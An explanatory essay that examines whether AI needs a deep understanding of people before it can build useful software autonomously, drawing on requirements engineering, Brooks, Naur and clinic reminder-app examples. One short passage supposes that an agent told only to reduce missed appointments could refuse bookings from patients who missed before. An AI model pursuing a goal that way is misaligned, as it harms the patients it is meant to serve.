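# Must AI Understand People Before It Can Build Useful Software on Its Own?

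## The claim, its three parts and the terms needed to test it

Programmers and AI researchers disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to understand people before it can create useful software on its own. Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can already write working code from a description in plain English. But someone also has to work out what the software should do and for whom, and sceptics think this takes a grasp of human needs that AI lacks and will lack for decades. That view combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

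### What a request leaves out

Suppose a clinic asks a programmer for "an app so patients stop missing appointments". Before writing any code, the programmer has to find out why patients miss them, because forgetting is only one reason. *Factors and Reasons Associated With Appointment Non-attendance in Hospitals* (Alturbag, 2024) reviews studies from around the world in which patients also missed appointments because they heard about them too late, couldn't get away from work, had no transport, or waited so long that they felt better or went elsewhere. In one of the studies, several patients had tried to cancel, but nobody at the hospital responded. An app that sends reminders, the obvious thing to build, wouldn't help those patients. They need a cancellation line that works, which the clinic didn't ask for.

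The reasons patients miss appointments also vary from place to place. *Predictors of loss to follow-up after radiotherapy in cancer patients* reports that, of 60 patients who dropped out of follow-up, 38% forgot and another 34% felt too ill to come or were already in hospital. *Follow-up attendance and documented reasons for non-attendance* covers 302 patients who missed their last visit in child and adolescent mental health care. Scheduling conflicts were the most common known reason, at 17.5%, but the records gave no reason in 36.8% of cases. A programmer who read only those records could miss the reasons for more than a third of the missed visits.

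Someone also has to decide which languages the reminders should use and how to reach patients with no smartphone. *Patient and carer perceptions and experiences of technology-facilitated appointment reminders in healthcare* (Rousaki, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, found that patients and carers were mostly satisfied with reminders, but that digital exclusion, language and confidentiality were recurring problems. Some patients share a phone with their family, so a text that names an HIV clinic might reveal a diagnosis.

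Software engineers have words for the things the programmer is collecting. The clinic's sentence is the *request*. The *intent* is what the clinic manager meant by it, including what she left unsaid, such as that the receptionists have no time for extra work. A *need*, such as the cancellation line, is anything that would improve someone's situation, whether or not they have asked for it. A *requirement* is a condition in the world that the software is supposed to bring about, in this case fewer missed appointments. A *specification* describes the program itself precisely enough to check the program against it, as in "the system shall send a text to the number on file 48 hours before each appointment". *Elicitation* is finding out needs and requirements by asking people, watching them or showing them drafts.

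A program can meet its specification and still leave the requirement unmet. *Two-way text message interventions and healthcare outcomes in Africa* pooled five randomised trials with 6,627 participants. People who received texts they could reply to were 1.03 times as likely to attend as people under standard care, which the reviewers counted as no improvement. Presumably the messages went out as designed. Reminders do better in some other settings. *Behavioural economic interventions to reduce health care appointment non-attendance* reports mixed results overall, but mailed reminders increased kept appointments in all five studies that tried them. So a programmer can't tell from the code whether a reminder app will improve attendance.

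This matters for automation because of what engineers call an *oracle*, any automatic check on whether a program's output is right, such as a set of tests, a proof checker or an existing program to compare against. An oracle for the 48-hour rule is easy to write, but there is none for "patients stop missing appointments", because the clinic has to use the app for some months and count the missed appointments.

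### How a coding agent works

A *coding agent* is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model receives the request and some of the project's files, then writes an action as text, such as a command to open a file, edit it or run the tests. An ordinary program around the model carries out the command and adds the result, including any error messages, to the text the model reads before writing its next action. This repeats until the tests pass, the model reports that it has finished, or the budget runs out. Earlier tools only suggested lines or small blocks of code, and the developer checked each one. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), developers now often accept AI-written code with little or no review.

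The loop is good at fixing anything that produces an error message, but a wrong guess about what somebody meant often produces none. In *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem*, Marron (2026) gives the example of a "wait" function that takes a duration as a whole number, with nothing in its signature to show whether the number means seconds or milliseconds. The agent has to look it up or guess. Marron thinks agents guess right in many cases, with a long tail of wrong assumptions. In the clinic's app, a test would probably catch the wrong time unit, but tests would catch the shared-phone problem only if somebody had already thought of it.

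### The argument as a chain

The sceptical argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The need premise: useful new software depends on knowing what people need.
2. The understanding premise: the AI itself must have that knowledge, and having it takes a deep understanding of people.
3. The timing premise: AI will not have such understanding for decades.
4. Therefore the autonomous creation of useful software is decades off.

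Any one of the premises can be false while the other two are true, and then the argument fails. The conclusion could still be true for an unrelated reason, for example if agents kept making ordinary engineering mistakes on large programs.

The need premise has the widest support and goes back at least to the computer scientist Fred Brooks in the 1980s. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) presents its newest form, that as AI gets better at generating code, more depends on good specifications written by people. In Stack Overflow's *The hardest part of building software is not coding, it's requirements* (2023), a programmer with 15 years' experience describes a team that wanted to survey people about COVID symptoms by text message. He asked what the system should do with an answer that matched none of the options. After more questions like this, the team dropped the project, which he counts as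 a success.

This is hard to argue with as a description of good practice, but it is weaker as a strict premise. Useful software meets a need by definition, but its builder didn't necessarily know about the need beforehand. A developer could release a hundred small programs and keep the ones people use. People also build plenty of software without much knowledge of needs. pragdave's *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise* cites a 1995 Standish Group survey in which almost a third of software projects were cancelled and only one in six finished on time and on budget, and it attributes this to people not knowing what they want. Human teams ran those projects, so a fair standard for an AI is not very high.

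Most of the disagreement is about the understanding premise. *When AI replaces programmers*, a 2017 post on the blog Code Without Rules, imagines a customer in 2030 asking "John the Software Genie" for software to calculate the volume of a house. The genie offers to look up the customer's own house in the city's database. The customer rephrases, and the genie asks for an address. After a few more rounds, the customer gives up and uses a spreadsheet. The genie asks questions, but never what the volume is for. The post asks, "How do you teach an AI to gather requirements?" It allows that an AI might one day understand people well enough, but doesn't say when.

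*The Requirements Of AI*, published in February 2026 on Hackaday, a site for electronics hobbyists, makes a related case at a time when AI was much better. The author says a good requirement is testable, such as "The system shall process at least 50 records per minute". "Many records" is not testable because one reader thinks of 50 and another of 1,000. (Strictly, a sentence about the system is a specification.) Engineers start with something broad, such as an underwater research station at 600 feet, and break it down into the number of researchers, the months between supply runs, then oxygen, food and structure. The author expects AI to write code from such requirements eventually. But a human told only "Design an underwater base" is more likely than an AI to know all the unspoken assumptions, and the author expects people to keep that edge "for the foreseeable future". This claim only compares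 people with AI, so an AI could be worse than a good systems engineer at filling in assumptions and still be good enough for a clinic.

There is a decent argument that the AI needs at least some of this ability. *AI for software engineering* (2025) points out that people get away with slightly wrong requirements because they expect programmers to apply common sense, whereas a code generator that works correctly will do what it was told, "rightly or wrongly". But common sense about clinics is much less than deep understanding, and people can supply much of the rest. The manager could write a page of answers, or the agent could draft the requirements and let her correct them. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) similarly recommends treating AI-written requirements as drafts for expert review and generating test cases from them, since writing the tests tends to expose missing conditions.

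Other writers make the premise much stronger. An article in Fortune (2024) lists empathy and a thorough understanding of business contexts among the "qualities AI cannot replicate". The software firm reinteractive, which has an interest in the answer, claims on its blog that AI will "never be able to truly build software for humans" because it will never experience being human. If that were true, the timing premise would not matter. But programmers routinely build software for patients whose illnesses they have never had, and they learn what those patients need by asking.

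No single text makes the whole argument. The closest is an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, published some time after 2018, at a time when autocompletion was the most widespread commercial use of machine learning in programming. In it, Chris Jermaine of Rice University describes a future in which an engineer tells the computer what a piece of software should do and the AI writes it, perhaps asking questions along the way. He and other researchers put this decades away. Justin Gottschlich of Intel Labs, a co-author of "The Three Pillars of Machine Programming", names the machine's grasp of the programmer's intention as the first pillar and thinks complete automation could take decades. The article therefore includes both a need for understanding and a timescale of decades, but it means understanding the programmer's goals, which is much less than understanding people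 in general. The future these researchers placed decades away also still had a person deciding at the start what to build.

### Three senses of "understand people"

One problem with the understanding premise is that "understand people" can mean three separate abilities. The first is predicting what people will do or prefer. Rousaki and colleagues mention models that use health records to identify the patients most likely to miss an appointment, so that the clinic can target its reminders. Such a model can work without representing any of the reasons patients miss appointments.

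Another is inferring what a request meant. Marc Brockschmidt of Microsoft Research says in Communications of the ACM that nobody should expect any system to get from "write an operating system" to something like Windows 10, because the speaker has many assumptions that the words don't capture. Even to sort a list, Siddhartha Rai points out in Communications of the ACM's *How AI Raises the Bar for Developers*, the AI has to know which records to sort, by which field, from which source and in what format for later use. Some of these gaps don't call for insight into people. To find out which database holds the clinic's bookings, for example, the agent has to look or ask.

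The last ability is discovering needs that nobody has voiced. The cancellation line is an example, at least from the clinic's side. Someone had to ask the patients who stayed away, or notice the unanswered calls. An AI or a person without access to the patients or the phone logs would fail here, however well they understood people.

None of these abilities includes wanting to help. A system can know what people want and not be disposed to provide it, or its owner may have it serve someone else. Clinics already do something similar. Samorani's *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling* describes how they use predictions to place the patients most likely to miss an appointment into overbooked slots, which reduces the provider's idle time. Patients in those slots tend to wait longer, and if these patients mostly belong to one demographic group, that group gets most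 of the long waits.

### How much direction people supply

"On its own" is just as slippery as "understand". It helps to separate four levels by how much people supply:

1. A specification with an oracle. The clinic has an old reminder program and wants the same thing in a modern language, so any difference in output counts as an error.
2. A loose request. "Make an app that reminds patients about their appointments."
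3. Only a goal. "Get missed appointments down." The AI decides whether software is the answer, and what software.
4. Nothing. The AI has a computer and a budget, and it picks missed appointments as a problem worth solving.

The clinic's original sentence falls between levels 2 and 3, since it names both an app and a goal.

Evidence at one level doesn't settle the others. Marron notes that the recent results closest to a "dark factory", where agents build whole applications with no human intervention, either copied an existing application or started from a full formal specification, which is often as large as the code itself. These level 1 results show that agents can produce a lot of correct code, but they barely test the understanding premise, because people had already done the understanding. The Stack Overflow author concedes this when he suggests that AI may be well suited to rewriting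 old COBOL systems, which somebody has already figured out.

At the other end, Sprengers (2023), in *Why It Will Always Be Hard To Write Useful Software*, predicts that AI "won't dream up software that remains valuable over decades". That could be true even if agents handle every loose request a clinic makes. The levels also aren't strictly ordered by difficulty. Copying an entire operating system at level 1 is probably harder than inventing a small, handy tool at level 4. Success at level 4 wouldn't prove that an AI understands people either, since it could have tried a thousand ideas and kept the one that caught on.

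## The arguments from theory

Most of the theory behind the sceptical argument is decades older than language models. It was meant to explain why building software is hard for human programmers, and the AI of the time mostly ran on hand-written rules. It makes a good case that somebody has to know what people need, but less of it bears on whether the machine has to know.

### Deciding what to build

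In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the work of building software into essential and accidental tasks. Essential work is the conceptual work of deciding what data the program holds, how the pieces relate and what the program does with them. Accidental work comes from the tools of the day, such as expressing those concepts in a programming language and fitting them into the available memory. If accidental work takes up a fraction *a* of all effort, a tool that removes it speeds the project up by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), so a tenfold gain requires *a* to be nine tenths. Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time, which puts *a* below one half, so even a perfect coding machine would less than double output.

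Brooks called deciding precisely what to build the hardest single part of the job. The client, he wrote, "does not know what he wants" and has almost never thought about the problem in enough detail. He believed that clients, even with an engineer's help, cannot state the exact requirements of a modern program before trying out some versions of it. Even "make it work like our old manual system" is too simple, because nobody wants exactly that. The clinic's receptionists might want to keep fitting patients in between appointments but stop copying out phone numbers twice, and they might only realise this when they see a first draft.

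Brooks considered AI and expected little from it. Speech and image recognition would help people express decisions they had already made, and he thought expressing them was the easy part. Expert systems apply rules collected from human specialists, so they need a specialist to begin with. He didn't discuss a machine that proposes what to build, so his essay doesn't show whether one is possible. His forecast also covered only the following decade.

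People who cite Brooks to argue that AI must understand people rely on only part of his argument. He listed four essential difficulties of software: it is complex, nobody can picture it, it has to conform to systems that other people designed in arbitrary ways, and it keeps changing as users find new uses for it. The first two would remain even if a program served nobody, and conforming to someone's odd file format mostly takes careful reading.

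One passage in the essay even weakens the need premise. In 1960, according to Brooks, the buyer of a two-million-dollar computer felt able to spend another $250,000 on a custom payroll program. By the 1980s the buyer of a $50,000 machine couldn't, so he bought a package and changed his payroll procedures to fit it. The packages themselves had hardly changed. People will bend what they want to fit software that is cheap enough, so a program can be useful to a firm whose particular needs its makers never studied. (The makers did know about payroll in general.)

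### What programmers know and can't write down

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Naur argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that code and documentation are by-products. He called this knowledge a "theory", a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

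Naur based his argument on two cases. In one, a group of programmers had written a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and a second group set out to extend it with the full code, the documentation and written design discussions. Several of the second group's major proposals still failed to use facilities described at length in the documentation, and would have added patches that undermined the structure that made the compiler simple and powerful. The original programmers spotted these problems instantly. In the other case, the people who installed and repaired a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories relied almost entirely on what they had learned from years of working with it. Customers' programmers, who had the documentation and guidance from the producer's staff, regularly got stuck on problems that the installers solved easily.

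The programmer also has to decide which parts of the world belong in the program. According to Naur, that decision "can only be made by someone who understands the whole world". This is partly right, though nobody literally understands the whole world. A programmer who doesn't know that some families share a phone won't think to leave the clinic's name out of a text message, however careful she is with the code.

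Naur also argued in 1985 that to modify a program well, a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles what the program already does. He thought no list of criteria could capture such resemblances, any more than it could capture the similarity of faces, tunes or the tastes of wine. This was a strong argument against machines at the time, but software now recognises faces after training on examples, without anybody writing down the criteria. So the lack of such a list no longer shows that a machine can't judge how a new demand resembles what a program already does.

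The compiler story isn't evidence that humans as such do better either, since the group that went wrong was made up of motivated people who lacked experience with that particular design. A coding agent that starts a task knowing only the project's files has much the same handicap, as does a newly hired programmer.

### Programming by another name

Another argument is that describing a program fully is already programming. Brooks quotes the software engineer David Parnas, who said that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than people had at the time. Parnas reasoned that in most cases one has to specify the method of solution as well as the problem. History gives him some support. *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a 1954 report promising that Fortran, an early programming language,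 would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", but programmers still had to write and debug their Fortran code.

Brooks allowed exceptions, such as program generators for sorting and for some differential equations. In those cases a few parameters describe the problem, many solution methods are already known, and there are explicit rules for choosing among them. He found it hard to imagine how this approach could extend to ordinary software.

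Dijkstra (1979), in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, thought that using English instead of code would make the problem worse. Formal symbols have to obey a few simple rules, which automatically exclude many kinds of nonsense, while ordinary language makes it easy to produce "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He also denied that the machine could simply take over some of the human's work, because communication between them is work too, and dividing the tasks badly can give both more to do. He suspected that machines programmed in our native tongues would be as difficult to make as to use.

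He was wrong about the difficulty of making them, at least for small programs, since language models turn plain English into working code. There is some evidence that he was right about the difficulty of using them. Wolfram (2016), in *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, describes writing exercises for a programming textbook. The early ones, such as making a list of the numbers from one to ten, were easy to put into words. For the later ones, Wolfram knew exactly what the code should be, but his English began to read like a patent. The computer scientist Littman, in *Will AI Render Programming Obsolete?*, reports a pilot study in which people recruited online explained a simple averaging problem to others. The explainers had passed a test of their own understanding, but the listeners could do the task only about half the time.

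The rate comes from one task in a pilot study, so the exact figure doesn't mean much. But the listeners were human, and if people often can't follow another person's description of a task this simple, some of the trouble must lie in the description. A machine that understood people perfectly might still have to ask what the speaker meant.

*The Three Pillars of Machine Programming* (Gottschlich, Carbin and colleagues, 2018) gives the most useful version of the argument, which is that describing any complex behaviour in the detail a machine requires "quickly becomes just programming by another name". People avoid this with each other by relying on shared context. Someone who asks a colleague for a list of machine learning researchers doesn't have to explain that this means searching the internet for people in universities and companies with relevant projects and publications. So unless the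 writer of a description has in effect written the program, the description has gaps that its reader needs shared context to fill.

This is probably the best theoretical argument for the understanding premise, because it puts the burden on whoever reads the request. But the context needed may be quite shallow. A request for "a login page" leaves dozens of details open, and nearly all of them have a conventional answer known to anyone who has seen enough login pages. A cancellation line for patients who can't get through, however, has no such convention.

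### Where knowledge of people enters

In the 1990s Pamela Zave and the software consultant Michael Jackson worked out exactly where facts about the world come into the design of a program. Their central formula is:

K, S ⊢ R

Here R is the requirement, S is the specification, and K is *domain knowledge*, meaning whatever is true of the world regardless of the software. The symbol ⊢ means that what is on its right follows logically from what is on its left. *A reference model for requirements engineering*, from a university course by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), calls the formula the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

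Jackson, in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, limits a specification to events that the machine and the world share, and the machine has to control whatever the specification constrains. A requirement can be about anything in the world. Take an app that reminds patients to take their pills:

- R: patients take every dose within an hour of the prescribed time.
- S: at each prescribed time the phone sounds an alarm, repeats it every ten minutes until the patient taps "taken", and records the tap.
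- K: patients keep their pills at hand and their phones within earshot, they miss doses only because they forget, and a patient who hears the alarm takes the pill at once.

The alarm sounds at eight, as S requires. According to K, the patient hears it, remembers and takes the pill. So she takes the dose on time, which is R. The reasoning is valid, and a programmer could test S for a month without finding a bug.

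Suppose a patient skips her blood pressure pill because it makes her dizzy, then taps "taken" to stop the noise. The program has done everything in S, but R fails because K was false. The app's log shows a patient who never misses a dose, so nobody could find the mistake by reading the log or the code. A designer who knew about the dizziness would have written a different specification, perhaps with a button for "I'm skipping this one" that alerts a nurse.

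*Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page based on Zave and Jackson's work, uses *designation* for an informal description of what a formal term refers to in the world. Part of the problem is that the designer meant "taken" to refer to swallowing a pill, but the program can only detect a tap on the screen.

Checking a design therefore means first checking that R follows from K and S, which a computer can do if all three are in formal notation. It also means checking that K is true, which requires finding out about patients. The first check can't show that K is true, because a false K can entail R just as well as a true one. A K that contradicts itself entails everything, so a careless list of assumptions could "prove" any app adequate. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of published research, reports that validating requirements depends heavily on domain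 knowledge.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that a specification gives the implementer enough to build the machine "without further environment knowledge". Knowledge about people is needed to get from the requirements (R) to the specification (S), so level 1 results provide little evidence about the understanding premise.

The formula requires K to be true but doesn't specify who has to know it. A nurse could tell the programmer about the dizziness, or an agent could find it in published studies of why patients stop taking their pills. Each item in K is also a fairly ordinary fact, and the hard part is finding out which ones are missing.

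### Forty unstated choices

A one-line request for the pill app leaves many choices open, such as how long the snooze lasts, what happens when a patient flies to another time zone, and whether relatives can see the log. Suppose there are 40 such choices, all independent, and an agent guesses each one correctly 95% of the time. The chance that it gets them all right is 0.95^40, or about 13%. At 99% per choice, the chance rises to 67%. To get all 40 right nine times out of ten, the agent would need to be right about 99.7% of the time on each choice.

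This calculation makes an agent that guesses well look hopeless partly because it treats the choices as independent, which they aren't. If the agent works out that most of the patients are over 75, it will probably get the type size, the alarm volume and the number of menus right together. If 40 choices depend on eight facts, and the agent gets each fact right 95% of the time, it gets everything right 66% of the time. The average number of wrong choices is still two, but the mistakes come in bunches, so there are more flawless apps and also more with many mistakes.

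Many wrong guesses also do little harm. If the snooze is too short, the patient changes a setting, but if the app handles time zones wrongly, a traveller might take a double dose. If only five of the 40 choices would do serious harm if wrong, an agent that gets each choice right 95% of the time gets all five right 77% of the time without asking anything. It could do better by recognising those five and asking about them. Researchers have started to test whether models ask clarifying questions when a request leaves something out.

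Counting to 40, however, assumes that somebody could list the choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, doubts this. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he imagines a device that makes a stated outcome happen by any route. Its owner wants his mother out of a burning building and asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her clear, killing her. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a window instead. Each new rule leaves other routes open, because people don't consider plans they would find appalling and so never think to forbid them.

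The same problem can arise in software. An agent told only to reduce missed appointments could refuse bookings from anyone who has missed one before. Most software requests are much safer than a wish, though, because the program can do only a few things and the customer can reject it.

In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that his essay shows machines would struggle to understand human values. He meant that human values are complex, which matters for what people would have to get a powerful AI to want. On the question of useful software, the essay supports the claim that short requests leave out a great deal, but it gives no reason to think AI can't fill the gaps.

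### People supply the intent

The easiest way to get around the understanding premise is for people to supply the knowledge themselves. For example, the clinic's manager can write out her answers, and the AI can build the software from them.

In *The Specification Paradox*, Tassio Sirqueira and Jessica Faciroli argue that better AI makes this human contribution matter more. That must be true if "matter more" means taking up a larger share of the work. Suppose a project takes 10 days of deciding what to build and 30 days of coding, and AI cuts the coding to 3 days. Deciding still takes 10 days, but it goes from a quarter of the work to about three quarters. We can't conclude anything from this about how well the AI understands people.

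Sirqueira and Faciroli also make the stronger claim that people have to write the specifications. They say that language models don't negotiate requirements by themselves, infer an organisation's unspoken goals or settle conflicts between the people involved. Their position article doesn't test those abilities. Its most relevant figures come from a study of regulatory compliance, in which GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 41% to 81% when the model saw a whole paragraph instead of an isolated sentence. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models, gained almost as much. These results show that models of that generation needed context and could use it, which doesn't rule out an agent fetching the context itself.

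Some researchers are building agents that write specifications. *WiseSpec* (2026) presents an agent that starts from a task description, follows the connections through an existing codebase and writes structured requirements with nine main attributes, then assesses and refines them before any coding starts. *iReDev* (2025) gives a group of agents knowledge such as technical vocabulary, industry processes and regulations to use at every stage from elicitation to validation. Both are evidence against the idea that specifications must be "human-produced".

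Codebases and regulations cover only some of K, however. They contain what earlier programmers decided and what lawmakers wrote, but not a patient's habit of tapping "taken" to stop the noise. And when people do supply the intent, the AI is working at level 1 or 2, which most people would not call creating software on its own.

### Checks and examples in place of intent

An automatic check can sometimes replace an understanding of what people want. A system generates candidate programs, runs the check on them and keeps those that pass, without using any information about why people want the result. Gottschlich and colleagues describe this as search through a space of possible programs. The space grows exponentially with the length of the code, and in 2018 such methods had trouble producing programs longer than about a dozen lines. A language model helps by proposing likely candidates, as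 in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which pairs a model with an automatic scorer.

Someone still has to define how a generated program will be checked. Gottschlich himself has remarked that the function that scores candidate programs can be as complex as the problem. Similarly, Brooks argued that even a perfect proof only establishes that a program meets its specification, and that much of the work lies in debugging the specification. Having an agent write its own tests doesn't solve this. Sirqueira and Faciroli warn that one misreading of an ambiguous requirement can spread to the code, tests and documentation together, so the tests pass even though the program is wrong.

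Many ordinary programs have no simple check for correctness. Daniel Yellin's 2023 viewpoint in Communications of the ACM gives the example of a program that examines the software on each of a company's servers and updates it wherever the server's configuration allows. A short list of inputs and correct outputs can't describe that job, and detailed tests often don't exist when the project starts.

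*On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, a column in Communications of the ACM, argues that there is a more basic obstacle. Even in simple formal versions, generating a provably correct program from a specification belongs to a class of problems called PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists generally believe that any method guaranteed to solve such problems takes exponentially many steps, about 2ⁿ for a specification of size *n*. At *n* = 100, that is a 31-digit number. The column adds that English can't make the problem easier, because it contains the formal specification languages.

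The theorems are sound, but they are about guaranteeing success even in the worst case. The same limits apply to human programmers, who write useful programs anyway, mostly by working on much easier cases and accepting some bugs. So the theorems don't show that AI lacks anything human programmers have, and they have nothing to do with understanding people.

Examples can replace a description too. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, works out how to transform text from a few examples, often only one. Clinic staff with a column of names like "Ada Lovelace" can type "Lovelace, A." once, and FlashFill fills in the rest. One example fits a vast number of programs, including one that prints "Lovelace, A." in every row. Gottschlich and colleagues explain that FlashFill succeeds because its designers restricted it to a small language for manipulating text and tuned how it chooses among programs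 that fit the examples.

Those preferences amount to knowledge of what people usually want when they retype a name. Later researchers showed that a system can learn such preferences from data, without designers setting them by hand. So FlashFill needs some knowledge about people, but not deep knowledge.

The method works in a narrow domain, but an example doesn't show what to do in cases unlike it, such as a patient with only one name. Gottschlich and colleagues note that combining examples with diagrams and partial code can specify more complicated behaviour, but they leave open how to scale this to rich tasks, including tasks that take several people to describe. Nobody can give examples for a whole hospital booking system, and the cancellation line would not be among the examples a clinic thought to give.

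### Trial, feedback and users who build for themselves

Brooks's remedy for clients who can't say what they want was to build a prototype quickly and show it to them. The prototype performs the main functions and skips the awkward cases, so clients can see what they asked for. He also recommended growing software in small steps from a version that runs but does almost nothing. Yellin agrees that trial and error is the best way to settle some requirements.

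Brooks's argument counts against the premise that AI must understand people first, more than those who quote him tend to notice. If even a good engineer can't work out the requirements in advance, then engineers don't succeed through deep foresight about people. An AI can also show people drafts, and it can show more of them when code takes little effort to produce.

Feedback greatly improves the odds of getting all 40 choices right. Suppose the agent guesses each choice with 95% accuracy, and the customer reviews the draft and catches four out of five wrong guesses. Errors per choice fall from 5% to 1%, and the chance of a fully correct app rises from 13% to 67%. A second round that worked equally well would raise it to 92%, but in practice it would catch a smaller share of the errors, because the mistakes that survive one look are hard to see. For example, the dizzy patient could use the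 pill app for a year without the clinic learning that anything was wrong.

Feedback also leaves out users who don't send any, such as patients who missed their appointments because the reminder was in the wrong language. Trial and error is a worse method for pill reminders than for photo filters, because bad drafts can harm patients.

Trial and error can go beyond testing drafts of a requested program. Wolfram describes a way of doing engineering that he compares to biological evolution. One searches the space of possible programs, perhaps a trillion at random, and looks at what they do, instead of writing a program step by step towards a goal. Something then has to pick out the useful ones. If the public does this by choosing among released products, the method needs a great many releases and enough users willing to try them.

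People who need software can also build it themselves. Brooks thought the most powerful productivity strategy for many organisations was to give workers personal computers with good general programs, such as spreadsheets, and "turn them loose". Many of these workers couldn't program but were good at solving new problems with the tools. Coding agents extend this to people who want more than a spreadsheet. A nurse who builds her own shift planner already has most of the K, so the agent only has to understand her requests.

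She still has to know whether the result is right. When Littman asked GPT for a program that computes averages, it sometimes used the wrong formula or rounded the numbers before averaging them. Someone who can read code can easily fix those bugs. Naur's warning also applies, since nobody may have a theory of the shift planner when it needs changing a year later. The arrangement works best for one's own needs. A clinic manager who builds the reminder app herself knows her receptionists well but may know little about the patients who stay away.

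### Whether understanding has to come first

The claim that AI must understand people before it can build useful software assumes that the two abilities develop in sequence. Language models may not have developed that way. Their training text includes code, manuals, code reviews, complaints about software and arguments about what a customer wanted. Training a model to predict the next word of such text should reward it for tracking what the writers wanted. On this view, a model gains some understanding of people while it learns to program, and the two improve together.

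Wolfram's account of building WolframAlpha, a system that answers factual questions, shows that a supposed prerequisite can turn out to be unnecessary. He had believed that a serious system for answering questions from human knowledge would first need a brain-like machine, which could then be given facts. In the early 2000s he decided that no sharp boundary separates intelligence from mere computation, and he built the system without such a machine. By 2009 it could answer all the reference-library questions that a computer faces in the 1957 film *Desk Set*. But WolframAlpha only answered questions that people put to it, so it doesn't show that an AI could work without understanding people's needs when nobody is asking it questions.

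Text is also a limited source. It covers general facts, such as that side effects make people skip pills, but not local ones, such as that nobody answers the phone line at a particular clinic. Yellin argues that there is a related difficulty, because the world keeps changing and a program for a new situation has to deal with things that no earlier program dealt with. An agent can partly get around this by reading new documents or asking questions, as a person would. Experiments can settle how much understanding models have picked up better than arguments about whether understanding must come first.

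### The end of programming

The strongest opposing prediction came from the computer scientist Matt Welsh in his January 2023 column "The End of Programming". As the Communications of the ACM column quotes him, Welsh believed that the conventional idea of writing a program "is headed for extinction". He predicted that trained AI systems would replace most software, and that an AI would write any simple programs people still needed. The columnist objects that the word "simple" makes the prediction impossible to refute, since any program that AI systems haven't replaced could count as simple. Operating systems and game engines don't look simple, and the columnist doubts that AI systems could replace them.

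Yellin's viewpoint, "The Premature Obituary of Programming", came out a month later and responds to the same prediction, though it doesn't mention Welsh. Yellin argued that models trained on existing code can't write programs for new kinds of hardware, new frameworks or new real-world problems, because the patterns aren't in the training data. He expected them to do badly with company-specific systems for the same reason. He noted that the programming competitions where AI had impressed people have fairly simple specifications, and that real systems can be orders of magnitude harder to specify. He expected progress where mistakes are tolerable and there is a lot of public code, but he didn't expect healthcare to adopt AI for writing code.

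Some of Yellin's argument depended on how the systems of the time worked. Codex and AlphaCode, the models he discussed, generated many candidate programs and threw away those that failed the supplied examples. He recommended feeding the results of tests and bug-finding tools back into the code, and coding agents now do much the same. An agent can also read a company's codebase while it works, as *WiseSpec* does, so private code no longer has to be in the training data. His point about specifications doesn't depend on the technology of the time.

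Welsh and the sceptics disagree partly because they are discussing different jobs. Welsh predicted that people would stop writing programs. Sirqueira and Faciroli expect much the same for implementation, but their argument is about who will say what the programs are for. Both could be right, since even a system that is "trained rather than programmed" needs someone to choose the training data and decide what counts as success.

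Wolfram thinks machines will get better and better at executing goals, but he sees no way to automate inventing them, because goals come from a person's biology, psychology and cultural history. Littman likewise writes that generative AI "can't pick the goal for you". Goals also change over time. Wolfram's example is that someone from a thousand years ago would find an hour on a treadmill bizarre.

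This may be true of goals in the sense of what a machine wants for itself, but building useful software doesn't seem to require the machine to have such goals. The patients already have the goal of seeing a doctor, and an AI at level 4 would only have to discover it, perhaps from complaints about the clinic's phone line. A person would normally start such a system with an instruction, even if it was only "make something people will pay for". That counts as a human goal in Wolfram's sense, but it gives the AI almost no information about what anyone needs.

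## Forecasts and expert surveys

The timing premise depends on a date, which the theoretical arguments don't provide. Of the many dated predictions about AI and software, nearly all are about when machines will write code once someone has said what the program should do, and very few are about when a machine could work out what is worth building.

### Predictions about who will write the code

In December 2017 four researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States predicted that "machines, instead of humans, will write most of their own code by 2040" (Billings, McCaskey and colleagues, *Will humans even write code in 2040 and what would that mean*, abstract). The body of the paper is more cautious and describes machines writing code "under human direction". In its example, a researcher asks a colleague how hot her coffee will be after ten minutes, "under standard assumptions".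 The colleague has to work out what those assumptions are before he can write the program, and the question is whether he has to be human. So the forecast includes some inference about what a request means, though any physicist would know most of the assumptions.

Billings and colleagues also thought that machine-generated code might become as common as self-driving cars would be "in the next couple of years". Self-driving cars have spread more slowly than they expected, and machine-generated code seems to have spread faster.

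The Communications of the ACM article in which Jermaine and Gottschlich put full automation decades away seems to date from 2019 or 2020. It cites a 2018 paper, and it still treats DeepCode, a Swiss company that the security firm Snyk bought in September 2020, as a startup. The researchers in it had specific reasons for expecting a long wait:

- Swarat Chaudhuri of the University of Texas said that neural networks were "really bad at doing things precisely" and couldn't program from start to finish.
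- PlinyCompute, a system that Chaudhuri and Jermaine developed with an $11 million US defence grant, couldn't write programs longer than 50 or 60 lines. Jermaine said that hardly anyone was studying how small pieces of code fit together into larger programs, because it seemed so hard.
- Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT said that public code rarely comes with a record of what its author wanted, so a system has little to learn from if it is to turn requests into code.
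- Brockschmidt said that ordinary language and examples are both weak ways of telling a computer what to do.

Most of these obstacles shrank within a few years, but the one Brockschmidt raised did not. Language models trained on ordinary text and code learned to turn requests into code, without anyone labelling the code with its author's intentions. Coding agents are still imprecise, but they run the code they write and correct many of their own errors.

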